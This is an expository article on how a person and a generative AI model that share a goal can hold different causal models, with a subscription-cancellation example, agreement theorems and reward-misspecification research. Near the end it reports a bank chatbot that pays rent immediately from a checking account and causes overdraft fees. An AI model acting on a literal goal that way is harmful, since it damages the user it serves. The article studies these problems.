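# Human–AI collaboration when the person and the generative model share a task but hold different causal models of it

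## What it means to share a task but not a causal model

People now do a good deal of their work with a generative model, an AI system that produces text, code or other content and is usually a large language model. The person and the system can work toward the same result with different causal models of the task, meaning different accounts of what would produce that result. This difference is a causal mismatch if it changes what they predict some action will do. They may then recommend different actions. They may also recommend the same action for different reasons, in which case the mismatch can stay hidden until circumstances change.

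### Late boxes and lapsed gifts

A company sells a monthly box by subscription, and too many customers cancel. The person in charge and the company's AI assistant (the system) share the objective of reducing cancellations. The person has noticed that couriers fall behind in the holiday season and that customers whose boxes come late often cancel. They conclude that lateness drives customers away, and they want to pay for faster delivery (action A). The system instead attributes the pattern to gifts. Many people buy a year's subscription as a holiday present, and it runs out a year later, in the same weeks when couriers are slowest, and the recipient doesn't renew. On this account, the holidays cause both the late boxes and the cancellations, which are otherwise unrelated. The system recommends renewal offers to gift recipients (action B).

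- The person: Season → Delay → Cancellation
- The system: Delay ← Season → Cancellation

Saying that software has beliefs is a manner of speaking. *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams* (Lindley, Burlin and colleagues, 2026) uses "understands" for an AI agent only in an operational sense, to refer to the representations it maintains and the actions it produces. The same restriction suits "believes". Whether language models hold anything that deserves to be called a causal belief is a separate question.

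The two lines above are arrow diagrams, technically called directed acyclic graphs ("acyclic" means that no route along the arrows leads back to its start). An arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly causes the second. A causal model is the set of beliefs about what causes what that such a diagram summarises, good enough to predict what would follow from an action. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018), a causal model also predicts which variables will vary together and what would have happened if something had been different.

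Predicting the result of an action differs from predicting what one will see, and the example turns on that difference. Write each model as a pair of equations, with every variable depending on its immediate causes:

- The person: Delay = f(Season), Cancellation = g(Delay)
- The system: Delay = f(Season), Cancellation = h(Season)

Observing Delay means reading its value while the equations run as usual. Intervening on Delay, written do(Delay), means replacing its equation with a chosen value and leaving the other equation unchanged. In the diagram, this removes the arrow that points into Delay. Similarly, in a randomised drug trial, a coin flip decides who takes the drug, so the usual influences, such as education or health insurance, no longer do. Paying for a faster courier is an intervention on Delay, or close to one. In the person's model, the new value enters g and changes the number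 of cancellations. In the system's model, h does not contain Delay, so the new value changes nothing else.

Suppose a quarter of boxes arrive late, and 12% of the customers who get a late box cancel, compared with 4% of the others, so the overall cancellation rate is 6%. The person expects punctual delivery to lower the overall rate to 4%, the rate among customers who already get their boxes on time. The system's model predicts that the rate will stay at 6%, because in that model lateness is only a sign of the season. In symbols, the person takes P(Cancellation | do(Delay)) to equal P(Cancellation | Delay), while in the system's model it equals P(Cancellation).

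The company's totals for late boxes and cancellations cannot show which model is right. The system's model would produce the same totals if 13% of customers cancelled in the holiday season and 3% outside it, with nine in ten late boxes and one in ten punctual ones falling in the season. Splitting the records by season would help. Among holiday customers, the person's model still predicts that 12% of the late group and 4% of the punctual group cancel, whereas the system's model predicts 13% for both. But a person who is sure about the couriers has little reason to think of checking this.

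Nobody can set the season, so the renewal offers in Action B act on a step that the system's diagram leaves out, the lapsing of gifts. A fuller drawing of that branch would be Season → Gift lapse → Cancellation, which is the same model in more detail. Whether a cause counts as direct depends on which variables the diagram includes, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, so a coarser description need not be a disagreement. Two colleagues who draw the short and long versions may expect the same result from every action that both versions can describe (the theory of causal abstraction makes this precise). The person and the system, however, expect different results. In the person's model, the season affects cancellations only through late boxes, so renewal offers should achieve next to nothing. In the system's model, faster couriers should achieve next to nothing.

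The person's causal model is part of their mental model of the task. Psychologists use the term "mental model" for the knowledge structures people use to describe, explain and predict the world, according to a review by Andrews, Lilly and colleagues, *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* (2022). Mental models are simplified, incomplete and often wrong in harmless ways. One of the review's examples is a calculator user who presses "clear" several times when once would do, a habit that works every time even though it rests on a false idea of the machine.

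### What a causal mismatch is not

Zahedi, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2022), in *A Mental-Model Centric Landscape of Human-AI Symbiosis*, define a task model as encoding, among other things, a party's beliefs about the task's objectives, the state of the world, and how the world may change by itself or in response to an action. Two parties can differ over any of these, but only a difference over how the world changes is a causal mismatch.

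In *Collaborative Causal Sensemaking*, Jain and Khurana (2026) separate the distance between the parties' models of the world, d_W, from the distance between their goals, d_G. They illustrate this with an invented physics teacher, Dr. Di, her AI assistant, Lev, and a student, Ty, who misapplies Newton's third law. If Lev attributes the error to a gap in Ty's grasp of diagrams while Dr. Di suspects that the wording confuses Ty, d_W is above zero. If Lev is optimising test scores while Dr. Di cares about conceptual depth, d_G is above zero. An assistant that prescribes yet another worksheet may have the wrong diagnosis or the wrong aim, and the recommendation alone is not enough to tell which.

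People also disagree because they have seen different things. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models this situation with an unknown state of the world Y, such as whether a patient has a disease. The human holds some information H about Y, the AI system supplies a signal A, perhaps from comparing the patient with similar past cases, and the human picks the decision with the lowest expected loss given both. The natural way to resolve a disagreement here is to share the information. If the person and the system both blamed late deliveries, and only the system had processed this week's courier reports, one message would bring them to agreement. In the actual example, they can look at the same spreadsheet and still disagree, because they differ over what the correlation in it means. The distinction is not perfectly sharp, because some information, such as the result of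 a trial with faster couriers, bears on the causal model itself.

The phrase "mental model" is the one most likely to mislead a reader of the research literature, because in studies of human–AI interaction it usually refers to the person's picture of the AI system. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues tested whether people understand a system's error boundary, meaning when the AI errs, so that they can decide when to accept its recommendation and when to override it. Sanchez, Yun and colleagues (2027), in *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, a workshop proposal, argue that researchers use the term interchangeably with neighbouring ones and elicit mental models with methods that rest on different assumptions, which makes results hard to compare.

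Zahedi and colleagues distinguish each party's model of the task from its model of the other party, and either model can be wrong when the other is right. One person may know exactly how often the assistant's forecasts fail and still reject its causal account of gifts, while another may accept that account but badly overrate the assistant's arithmetic. So an experiment that teaches people when an AI system errs has not measured whether their causal model differs from the system's, and it may well have left any difference unchanged.

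### The forms a mismatch takes

The subscription company can supply an example of each of the main forms.

- A missing cause: the person's model has no place for lapsing gifts, through which the season raises cancellations without any box being late.
- A reversed arrow: the person thinks late boxes make customers cancel, while in the system's model customers who have already decided to leave stop updating their address, and their boxes arrive late for that reason.
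- A different strength: both models contain Delay → Cancellation, but the person expects punctual delivery to prevent a third of cancellations and the system's estimate is one in fifty.
- A different belief about what the system's own actions do: in the system's model its renewal offers reach gift recipients, while the person knows that the company holds only the buyers' addresses.

A missing cause does the most harm when it acts on two variables at once. If the person had left out the season, they would have seen delays and cancellations rise together, and their causal model could have explained this only by having one cause the other. Researchers mark a latent common cause with a double-headed arrow between the two variables, but a person will draw that arrow only if they suspect such a cause exists.

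A difference in the strength of an effect is harder to see, because the two diagrams are identical. The graph contains less information than the equations behind it, since it shows which variables depend on which others but not how much. Two parties who find the same arrows in their diagrams and conclude that they agree may still disagree widely about whether faster couriers are worth the money.

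A person's beliefs about what the system's actions do can belong both to their model of the task and to their model of the AI. Zahedi and colleagues treat a party's model of itself, including the actions it thinks it can perform, as part of its model of the task, so a disagreement about what those actions bring about can count as causal. Sanchez and colleagues give an example from programming. A user who believes that a coding agent cannot read the files named in .gitignore, a list of files for version-control software to skip, may send sensitive data to an outside provider as a result. This false belief about the system is also a false belief about what will happen when the user sets the agent to work, and the latter is what matters for the task.

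### From human teams to generative models

In 1993 Sharon Converse, Janis Cannon-Bowers and Eduardo Salas proposed the shared mental model as a way to study training in human teams. According to Andrews and colleagues, they hypothesized that members who understand the task and one another in similar ways can predict what their teammates will need and do, and so coordinate better. Converse and her colleagues gave each member up to four models: the task, the equipment, the teammates, and how the team interacts. Later authors often reduce these to a task model and a team model. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), a review of human–AI collaboration, applies all four to teams that include an AI system. A causal mismatch falls under the task model. The error boundary that Bansal and colleagues studied falls under the equipment model if the AI counts as a tool, or the teammate model if it counts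 as a colleague.

There is fairly good evidence from human teams that sharing models goes with better performance. In a field study of 71 military combat teams, similarity in both kinds of model predicted team performance. Such studies typically compare survey answers or concept maps by counting the links that two people have in common. Those links need not be causal, so the studies measure something close to causal agreement but broader.

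Similar models can also be inaccurate, since teammates can agree and all be wrong. Andrews and colleagues point out that agreement is enough where the exact rule is unimportant, as with the convention of passing on the right in a corridor, but that other parts of a task have an objectively right answer. There is a right answer to why customers cancel. If the system adopted the person's diagram, their models would match, but the company might spend its money on couriers without reducing cancellations. A team's models also don't need to overlap completely. Lindley and colleagues write that members may hold different interpretations, and even disagree, as long as they understand the differences well enough to coordinate.

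Mark Lycett and Chris Partridge used the term "epistemic divergence" in 2009, in an article on building business information systems, for the gap between what exists in a business and what its software has on record. For example, a database may list John Doe once as a client and once as a user, with no way to tell that both records refer to the same man. Liza cites them for the term in *A Prototype Algorithm for Epistemic-Qualitative Reasoning Simulation*, a 2025 workshop paper, but uses it for differences in belief or knowledge between a human and a generative AI system that pursue the same goal. Her formal model concerns the case in which the two believe that different actions cause the goal. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) uses the phrase more broadly, for differences in how people and language models arrive at judgements. Causality is one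 of seven such differences, which can persist even when the person and the model give the same correct answer.

Liza's paper and Jain and Khurana's research agenda address the mismatch in causal models between people and generative AI most directly, but neither includes observations of users. Liza offers a short proof and a simulation of two programmed agents. Jain and Khurana call for training AI systems to build and revise causal models jointly with people, and their proposal includes an invented classroom. Evidence of what happens when real people and real systems disagree about causes has to come from neighbouring research on planning, causal reasoning and people working with language models.

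## How different causal beliefs lead to different actions

In August 2025, Liza presented a formal model of this problem at a workshop on qualitative reasoning, a branch of AI that uses symbols and relations instead of exact quantities. Its two agents, a human A_H and a generative AI system A_G, share a goal, C. For the subscription company, C would be fewer cancellations, action A would be using faster couriers, and action B would be making renewal offers.

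### Liza's proof and simulation

Each agent i has a set of beliefs, B_i, and within it a smaller set, K_i, of the propositions it trusts. Liza calls the smaller set knowledge, although nothing in the model requires its contents to be true. An entry CAUSE(x, y) means that the agent believes action x causes outcome y. The action rule, a_i = f(K_i, goal), selects an action that the agent's knowledge connects to the goal. A risk function then compares the two selections:

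- Risk = HIGH if a_H ≠ a_G
- Risk = LOW if a_H = a_G

Liza makes five assumptions:

- A1: both agents have the goal C.
- A2: the human believes CAUSE(A, C).
- A3: the system believes CAUSE(B, C).
- A4: K_H = {CAUSE(A, C)} and K_G = {CAUSE(B, C)}.
- A5: neither agent can update its reasoning or beliefs.

Her theorem is that if the agents have incompatible causal beliefs about how to achieve a goal C, their actions could diverge, which leads to high epistemic risk. The proof substitutes the assumptions into the definitions. The person's beliefs K_H and the goal give the action a_H = DO(A), while the generative model's beliefs K_G and the goal give a_G = DO(B). Since A and B are different actions, a_H ≠ a_G and the risk is HIGH.

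The simulation runs the same two agents through four time steps. At each step, the program picks a world state, which is a set of facts, and shows some of them to the agents. Each agent adds what it observes to its beliefs, extracts the CAUSE entries from its knowledge and chooses an action. The program also gives them an ambiguous fact, labelled UNKNOWN, which neither agent uses to revise its causal belief. Liza's log follows.

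| Step | World state | Human | System | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | C, B | DO(A) | DO(B) | HIGH |
| 1 | A, B | DO(A) | DO(B) | HIGH |
| 2 | C, A | DO(A) | DO(B) | HIGH |
| 3 | A, B | DO(A) | DO(B) | HIGH |

Liza concludes that a difference in causal reasoning alone is enough to keep two agents from converging, even when they share the same goal and observations. She recommends that designers give AI systems explicit ways to share and revise their reasoning, because making outputs match may not change the assumptions behind them.

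### Why the simulation could not have come out differently

The recommendation may well be right, but the simulation is not evidence for it. Assumption A5 prevents both agents from revising their beliefs, so the disagreement persists because Liza programmed it to. She justifies the assumption for the AI system by arguing that its beliefs are unlikely to change without further training. But a language model's answer also depends on the conversation so far, so one sentence about gift subscriptions may change its recommendation without retraining. She gives no justification for fixing the human's beliefs.

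An agent able to learn would have found reasons for doubt in the log. At steps 1 and 3, A and B are both present but C is absent, which counts against the belief that either one reliably produces C. C also occurs without A at step 0 and without B at step 2.

The program also doesn't score outcomes. It draws each world state independently of the agents' actions at the previous step, so DO(A) can't affect whether C occurs. It hides the true cause from both agents and doesn't log it. A reader therefore can't tell whether the human or the system had the better plan, or how much harm their disagreement did.

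The theorem has a related weakness. Liza defines high risk as a difference between the actions, so proving it only requires showing that the actions differ. CAUSE(A, C) and CAUSE(B, C) can also actually both be true, just as water and foam can both put out fires. The agents act differently because each knows only one way to reach C. If they pooled their knowledge, each would know two ways, and the action rule would have no basis for choosing between them, because a CAUSE entry doesn't include the likelihood or size of the effect.

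The risk function also differs from the algorithm. In the pseudocode, risk is HIGH if the actions differ or if K_H is not contained in K_G, meaning that the human knows something the system does not. The formula, which Liza gives twice, tests only the actions. Her results are the same either way because the actions differ at every step. In other cases, the extra test would catch some mismatches that the formula misses, but it would also flag any trivial fact that the person knows and the system lacks. It checks only for knowledge missing from the system, so a system that shared all the person's knowledge but added a false belief about gifts would pass if it chose the same action.

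Comparing actions can mislead in both directions. Different actions may be a harmless division of labour, as when the company can afford both measures and the person arranges the couriers while the system drafts the renewal offers. The person and the system can also choose the same action because of different causal beliefs. For example, both might recommend replacing the December box with an emailed voucher. The person recommends it because an email can't get stuck at a depot, and the system because a voucher gives gift recipients a reason to renew. Liza's formula rates this case as LOW risk. But if the company finds a courier the next year that is never late, the person will want to go back to boxes while the system will still recommend vouchers.

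### Putting probabilities on the causes

Most of these faults come from treating a causal belief as something an agent either has or lacks, and using degrees of belief fixes many of them. Suppose that either late boxes cause the cancellations (the delay hypothesis) or the season causes them through lapsing gifts (the season hypothesis), but not both. Success means bringing cancellations below a target that both parties accept. If the delay hypothesis is true, faster couriers succeed with probability 0.7 and renewal offers with probability 0.2. If the season hypothesis is true, these probabilities are swapped.

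The person gives the delay hypothesis a probability of 0.8, and the system gives it 0.3. Each then works out the chance of success by weighting the two cases:

- The person, couriers: 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.60
- The person, renewal offers: 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.30
- The system, couriers: 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.35
- The system, renewal offers: 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.55

They have one payoff and make two choices, and neither has made a mistake in the arithmetic. (The calculation takes for granted that the target doesn't itself depend on anyone's causal model, which is not always so.)

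The probabilities also determine how much yielding would lower the chance of success, which is 0.30 by the person's estimate and 0.20 by the system's. If p is the probability that someone gives the delay hypothesis, couriers succeed with probability 0.2 + 0.5p and renewal offers with probability 0.7 − 0.5p, so the two actions are equally likely to succeed at p = 0.5. Two parties at 0.52 and 0.48 recommend different actions, and Liza's function rates their disagreement as HIGH, though each expects to lose only 0.02 by yielding. The function gives a rating of LOW to two parties at 0.99 and 0.51 because they recommend the same action, even though they hold very different views of why customers leave.

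The same calculation can be applied to the division of labour. Assume that, given the true cause, the two measures succeed or fail independently. Doing both then fails only if each measure fails, so the chance of success is 1 − 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.76 under either hypothesis. The person and the system therefore give the combined plan the same chance of success, and their disagreement about the cause matters only for deciding who pays for two measures when one might be enough.

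If both parties instead gave the delay hypothesis a probability of 0.8 but the season was the true cause, they would agree on couriers. Their probability of success would be 0.2, compared with 0.7 for renewal offers.

The person and the system can also disagree about what to do when they give the delay hypothesis the same probability. Suppose both put it at 0.8, but the system estimates that couriers would succeed only a quarter of the time even if delays were the cause. Its estimated chance of success is then 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.24 for couriers and still 0.30 for renewal offers, so it recommends the offers. Asking each party which cause is more likely would not reveal this difference.

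### When talking removes the difference

Whether the person and the system can reach one recommendation through discussion depends on where the 0.8 and the 0.3 came from. A prior is the probability someone assigns before receiving a piece of information, and a posterior is the probability they assign afterwards. Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that if two people have the same prior, and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, those posteriors are equal, even if the two have quite different information. Common knowledge means that each knows both posteriors, knows that the other knows them, knows that the other knows this, and so on without end.

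To prove this, let P be the smallest event that is common knowledge between the two people. One person's information divides P into separate cases, and because that person's posterior is common knowledge, it has the same value, q1, in every case. The probability of the event in question given P is an average of the posteriors in these cases, so it is also q1. The same reasoning for the other person gives q2. Both people share a prior, so these are the same probability, and q1 = q2.

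Common knowledge requires more than each person knowing the other's posterior. Aumann gives an example with four equally likely states in which one person's posterior is 1/2 and the other's is 1/3. Each knows the other's posterior, but they can still disagree because one of them isn't sure that the other knows both figures. According to Aumann, two people can meet the condition in practice by telling each other their posteriors and trusting each other.

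He illustrates the process with a coin of unknown bias, where both people at first consider every bias equally likely. Each tosses it once in private, and one sees heads and the other tails. Their probabilities for heads on the next toss are 2/3 and 1/3. After exchanging these numbers, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2. If neither knows how many tosses the other made, one exchange may not be enough, since 2/3 can come from one toss or from four. They then have to keep exchanging and revising their figures until the figures match.

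The subscription company could be in the same position. Suppose the person and the system both initially gave the delay hypothesis a probability of 0.5. The person then read complaints that were four times as probable under that hypothesis, which raised the person's probability to 0.8. The system processed order records that favoured the season hypothesis by 7 to 3, which lowered its probability for the delay hypothesis to 0.3. If the complaints and the records are independent given the true cause, each party can multiply the odds, 4/1 × 3/7 = 12/7, to get a probability of about 0.63 for the delay hypothesis. At 0.63, couriers succeed with probability 0.52 and renewal offers with 0.38, so both now recommend couriers. They could reach this agreement by sharing only their updated probabilities, without the complaints or the records, because both starting probabilities were known.

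The amount of communication needed is probably not the main obstacle to agreement. Aaronson's *The Complexity of Agreement* (2005) found that when two people share a prior, the number of messages they need to approximately agree depends on how close they want to be and how often they may fail, but doesn't grow with the number of possible states of the world. Aaronson concluded that complexity is not a major barrier and that attention should return to the origin of differences in priors.

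### When the priors differ

Now suppose that the person and the system have seen only the company's totals, which fit both hypotheses equally well and so change neither party's probability. The person's 0.8 comes from years of trouble with couriers, and the system's 0.3 comes from its training. These are their priors, and announcing them reveals no evidence that the other party lacks. Aumann acknowledged this limit, writing that reconciling probabilities makes sense when people are implicitly exchanging information, but not if their priors differ "innately".

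New evidence can lead the person and the system to the same decision even though they still disagree about the cause. The person's odds for the delay hypothesis are 4 to 1 and the system's are 3 to 7, so the person's are a little over nine times as high. If both agree on how probable a piece of evidence is under each hypothesis, it multiplies both odds by the same factor, and the ratio between them stays the same. Evidence three times as probable under the delay hypothesis, perhaps from a pilot with faster couriers in one city, would raise the person's probability for that hypothesis to 0.92 and the system's to 0.56. Both would then recommend couriers.

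Whether reasonable people can have different priors is an old dispute. The economist John Harsanyi argued that people who have always received the same information have no rational basis for different probabilities. In *Are Disagreements Honest?*, Hanson and Cowen (2007) take a similarly strict view of everyday disagreement. They suggest that much of it comes from random influences and from each person's prior belief that they reason better than others, and they point out that people disapprove of such self-favouring priors in others. A manager who dismisses the gift theory because it came from software might hold such a prior. But a person and a language model got their starting points in such different ways that a common prior would be a surprising coincidence, even if they ought to have one.

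Not knowing the other party's prior causes further trouble. When the system reports 0.3, the person may be unable to tell how much of that number comes from order records and how much from the system's prior. In *Public Disagreement*, a model of repeated communication between people with different priors, people eventually reveal all their private information if their priors are correlated, but never all of it if their priors are independent. A system that reported its evidence along with its recommendation would avoid part of this problem.

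To have different priors, both parties must still be considering the same hypotheses. Aumann's theorem requires both people to share a single set of possible states, and a person whose causal model leaves out lapsing gifts doesn't share the system's set. That person has never assigned the season hypothesis a probability, even a low one. Bayes's rule only updates the odds between hypotheses already under consideration, so it cannot add the missing one. The system can introduce it by mentioning the gifts. But Bayes's rule doesn't determine how much probability the new hypothesis should then take from the courier hypothesis, and two sensible people might choose different amounts.

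### Open disagreement inside firms

Economists have studied parties who want the same project to succeed but disagree about how. Eric Van den Steen of Harvard Business School models a principal, who is in charge, and an agent, who does part of the work. Both make decisions that affect the outcome, and they may openly disagree about which decisions are most likely to lead to success, although neither has private information. He uses this setup to study authority, the right to give orders and have others obey them. Authority can settle which action to take when an exchange of opinions doesn't. The person has that authority in most current uses of generative models, so the company would buy faster couriers, but the person and the model would still disagree about the causes.

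People can also avoid disagreement by choosing colleagues who share their beliefs. Van den Steen argues in *On the Origin of Shared Beliefs (and Corporate Culture)* that people prefer such colleagues because they can expect them to make the choices they would consider right. Beliefs in a firm also converge as its members learn from the same experience. His model predicts that, from an outsider's perspective, firms on average invest too much in shared beliefs. Someone who chose an AI system by how often it agreed with them would be making a similar investment.

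Disagreement can even increase output. *Team Disagreement and Productive Persuasion* (Bonomi, 2025) models coworkers who choose how hard to work in each of two periods and who know each other's priors about how productive the available technologies are. More effort makes a breakthrough more likely, and a breakthrough reveals the technology's true value to everyone. When two technologies are equally good but two coworkers disagree about which is better, they produce more on average than any like-minded pair, because each works harder early on in the hope of a breakthrough that will persuade the other. The benefit disappears if the coworkers wrongly assume that they agree.

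Bonomi's result shows that different actions toward a shared goal are not always dangerous. It depends on actions having visible results and on people changing their minds when they see them, both of which Liza's simulation excludes. The result may not carry over to a person working with a language model, because it works through motivation. A sceptical assistant might well spur a person to prove it wrong, but there is little reason to expect a model to try harder because its user has doubts.

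### Agreement without a common prior

Recent theoretical work on human–AI alignment tries to reach something like Aumann's conclusion without assuming a common prior. Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, analyses any number of people and AI systems that must reach approximately the same expectations about any number of objectives. He measures their initial disagreement by a prior distance, which is zero only if they share a prior. For two parties with one prior each, it is the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. The person's prior (0.8, 0.2) and the system's (0.3, 0.7) are 1 apart; the maximum distance is 2.

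In Nayebi's procedure, the agents announce their expectations and use each other's messages to rule out states of the world, until an algorithm can construct a prior consistent with everyone's beliefs. They all then adopt this prior and continue as Aaronson's agents would. The number of messages needed to find the prior grows in proportion to the number of possible states. For agents with limited computing power, Nayebi's upper bound on the number of computations exceeds the number of atoms in the universe, even with two agents, a shared prior, a single task and very loose tolerances. Because this is an upper bound, real agents might need far fewer computations, but he also proves that for one family of procedures, some starting beliefs make an exponential number unavoidable.

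Causal disagreement casts doubt on the step in which the parties rule out states. Suppose neither the person nor the system has information that distinguishes the delay hypothesis from the season hypothesis. Announcing 0.8 and 0.3 rules out neither hypothesis, and no single prior is consistent with both numbers. It is hard to see how the procedure could end unless one party gave up its view.

*Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) replaces the common prior with a condition on track records. Each day a new case arrives, such as a patient, and a doctor and a predictive model receive different information about it. The model and the doctor take turns making predictions, starting with the model, until their predictions are within some tolerance ε of each other. Then both learn the true outcome. The model has to be calibrated within the conversation. For example,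 across all the days when it predicted 30% just after the doctor predicted 50%, the event must have happened 30% of the time. The doctor's predictions must meet the matching condition.

If both meet the condition, then over enough days they agree on all but a fraction δ of them within 1/(ε²δ) rounds, and on those days their final predictions are more accurate than what either began with. In another version, they exchange only recommended actions and stop when each considers the other's choice within ε of the best, which takes at most 1/(εδ) rounds. With ε and δ both at 0.1, the limits are 1,000 rounds for predictions and 100 for actions. These are worst cases. By this standard, the person and the system at the subscription company start well short of agreement, since each thinks the other's action is at least 0.20 worse than the best. Collina and colleagues also show how to make any predictive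 model meet its side of the condition efficiently, but no algorithm can ensure that a given doctor meets the other side.

Exchanging only recommendations also has drawbacks. *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (2026) shows that the value gained by agreeing on a best action falls exponentially with the problem's communication complexity, which is roughly how much the parties would have to tell each other to choose well. People can also agree without learning anything from each other. Suppose two people each see the result of one of two fair coin flips, and both are asked for the probability that the coins match. Both immediately say 50%, although together they know the answer. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) proves that agreement does lead to accuracy when the information satisfies a condition called rectangle substitutes. Roughly,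 one party's information must be worth less to someone who already has the other's, which isn't true of the two coins.

A more basic difficulty with causal disagreement is that these protocols compare predictions of an outcome that both parties later observe. In the version with actions, they can also work out from the outcome how well the rejected action would have done. But if the subscription company pays for couriers and cancellations fall, it still doesn't know what renewal offers would have achieved. If it changes nothing, the person and the system both forecast a cancellation rate of 6%, both turn out to be perfectly calibrated, and the protocol ends in its opening rounds with the two in full agreement. They still differ about P(Cancellation | do(Delay)), which the person puts at 4% for punctual boxes and the system at 6%, but forecasts that assume no change can't reveal this difference.

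## When the objective itself depends on the person's causal model

Liza's two agents share a goal by assumption, as did the person and the system in the calculations about couriers and renewal offers. A real person has to put the goal into words or numbers, and the wording tends to reflect some of their causal model. Cancellations can take months to show up, and the person at the subscription company is sure that late boxes cause them, so they might ask the system to deliver as many boxes as possible on time instead of asking it to reduce cancellations. If lapsing gifts are the real cause, the system could do this perfectly and just as many customers would cancel as before.

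The person and the system agreed that the boxes should be on time, but the person wanted this only because of a causal belief that the system didn't share.

### A reward that works in only one model

*Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) formally describes how such instructions go wrong. It uses a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical description of an agent that acts step by step. The process has a set of states, a set of actions, a starting state, and a transition function that gives the probability of each next state after each action. A reward function assigns a number to each state-action pair, and a discount factor makes later rewards count for less. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state, and an optimal policy has the highest expected total of discounted reward.

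Mechergui and Sreedharan call everything except the reward the domain, and they distinguish two domains. D^H is the domain as the human believes it to be, including what the human thinks the AI agent can do. D^R is the domain used by the agent, which they call a robot, though it needn't have a body. Causal beliefs are represented in the transition function, so a causal mismatch is a difference between the transition functions of D^H and D^R.

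The human's wishes form an expectation set, E^H. Each expectation picks out some states and limits how often the agent should be in them, with later visits discounted. A state to avoid gets a frequency of exactly 0, and a state to reach gets a frequency above 0. Nobody is supposed to carry these numbers in their head. The set is only a general way of writing down wishes about where the agent should and shouldn't end up. Two definitions then connect the wishes to the reward:

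- A reward is human-sufficient if every policy that the human thinks the agent might choose under it meets all the expectations in D^H.
- A human-sufficient reward is misspecified if some policy that is optimal for it in D^R fails at least one expectation there.

Suppose the person at the subscription company expects a cancellation rate below 5% and gives the system a point for every box that arrives on time. The reward is human-sufficient because the person's model predicts a 4% rate when boxes arrive on time, but it is misspecified because the system's model predicts 6%.

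Mechergui and Sreedharan use an example with two switches to show that a better choice of reward may not be available. An agent can press the left or right switch. One leads to a safe end state and the other to an unsafe one, and the agent can do nothing more once it reaches either. A supervisor wants the agent to reach the safe state and never enter the unsafe one. The supervisor believes that the left switch leads to safety, but in D^R the right switch does.

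In D^H, only pressing left meets the expectations. A human-sufficient reward must therefore satisfy r(left) ≥ r(right). Otherwise, the supervisor would predict that the agent presses right and ends up in the unsafe state. The agent compares the same two numbers, so pressing left is also an optimal policy in D^R. There it leads to the unsafe state, so the reward is misspecified. The agent could reach the safe state by pressing right once, but only a reward with r(right) > r(left) would guarantee that, and the supervisor would reject such a reward as a mistake. This proves the paper's Theorem 1, that for some pairs of domains and some expectation sets, every human-sufficient reward is misspecified.

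The proof depends on rewarding actions. The agent can't act in the end states, so the only pairs of state and action that can earn a reward are the two presses. If the supervisor could reward arrival in the safe state instead, one reward would suit both models. The supervisor would expect the agent to press left, but the agent would press right and reach the safe state. Mechergui and Sreedharan do attach rewards to states alone in their experiments. The theorem is still true, since it is only a claim that such cases exist, but the example is mainly a warning about rewarding the means instead of the end. People often do this. Mechergui and Sreedharan cite evidence that people build their solution strategies into a reward along with their goals. Giving a point for every punctual box rewards the means in the same way as rewarding the left press.

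### Aiming at the expectations instead

Some earlier methods try to infer one true reward from the reward a person wrote down. Inverse reward design (Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017), for example, treats the written reward as evidence about the person's real objective. But the two-switch example has no hidden reward to find. The reward for pressing left produces what the supervisor wants in D^H but is the wrong reward to maximise in D^R. Mechergui and Sreedharan conclude that the idea of a single true reward no longer holds when the domains differ. The supervisor's expectations do carry over between domains, so the agent's objective in their work is to find an expectation-aligned policy, one that meets all of E^H in D^R, or to recognise that none exists.

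The agent can't see E^H, so it must infer it from the reward. Mechergui and Sreedharan's algorithm does this for the simplest expectations, which are states to reach and states to avoid. It assumes the agent knows D^H and the human expects optimal behaviour. If some optimal policy in D^H visits a state, the human can't have meant to forbid it, since they accepted the reward. If the human requires a state, every optimal policy in D^H must visit it. The agent can therefore list the states that might be forbidden and those that might be required, though the lists will usually include states that the human neither forbids nor requires. It then looks for a policy in D^R that avoids every state on the first list and visits every state on the second. If there is none, it asks the human about the states that prevent one ("do I need to avoid s?") and tries again.

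The list of possibly forbidden states includes states the human never mentioned because they thought them impossible, such as a robot jumping onto a table. Including these states is useful because they are the side effects that a person with a faulty model of the robot is least likely to forbid.

In tests on five kinds of small grid world, with human models that contained mistakes about walkways, doors or obstacles, the algorithm asked an average of 1.4 to 14.25 questions, depending on grid type and size. A simplified version of inverse reward design, which asked no questions, violated an average of 0.9 to 6 expectations. A program stood in for the person and answered every question correctly, and the agent had an exact copy of D^H from the start, which no real assistant has.

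The framework checks the expectations in D^R, which was correct in the grid worlds, but a generative model's D^R may be wrong. The subscription company's system, for example, may be wrong about gifts. If it is, a plan that satisfies the person's wishes only under the system's causal model could turn out worse than the person's own plan. If nobody knows which model is right, a plan that should succeed under both, such as paying for both measures, is safer.

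### Requests that leave something out

*Goal Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2023) studied a simpler setting a year earlier, with no rewards or probabilities. A state is the set of facts that are true in it, and a goal is a set of facts that must be true at the end. G^H is the goal the human states, and G* is everything the human wants. The stated goal is misaligned if some sequence of actions, starting from the real situation and following D^R, ends in a state that contains all of G^H but not all of G*.

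*Do You Even Know What I Want?* (Sikes and Sreedharan, 2026) gives the example of a customer who asks a bank's chatbot to pay the rent, expecting it to schedule a credit card payment for the end of the month. The chatbot picks the optimal plan for the request as stated and pays immediately from the customer's checking account. This empties the account and triggers overdraft fees that the customer can't pay.

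- G^H = {rent paid}
- G* = {rent paid, by credit card, at the end of the month}

The chatbot's final state contains the first set but not the second. Both the customer and the bank would have said the chatbot was pursuing the customer's goal until the fees arrived.

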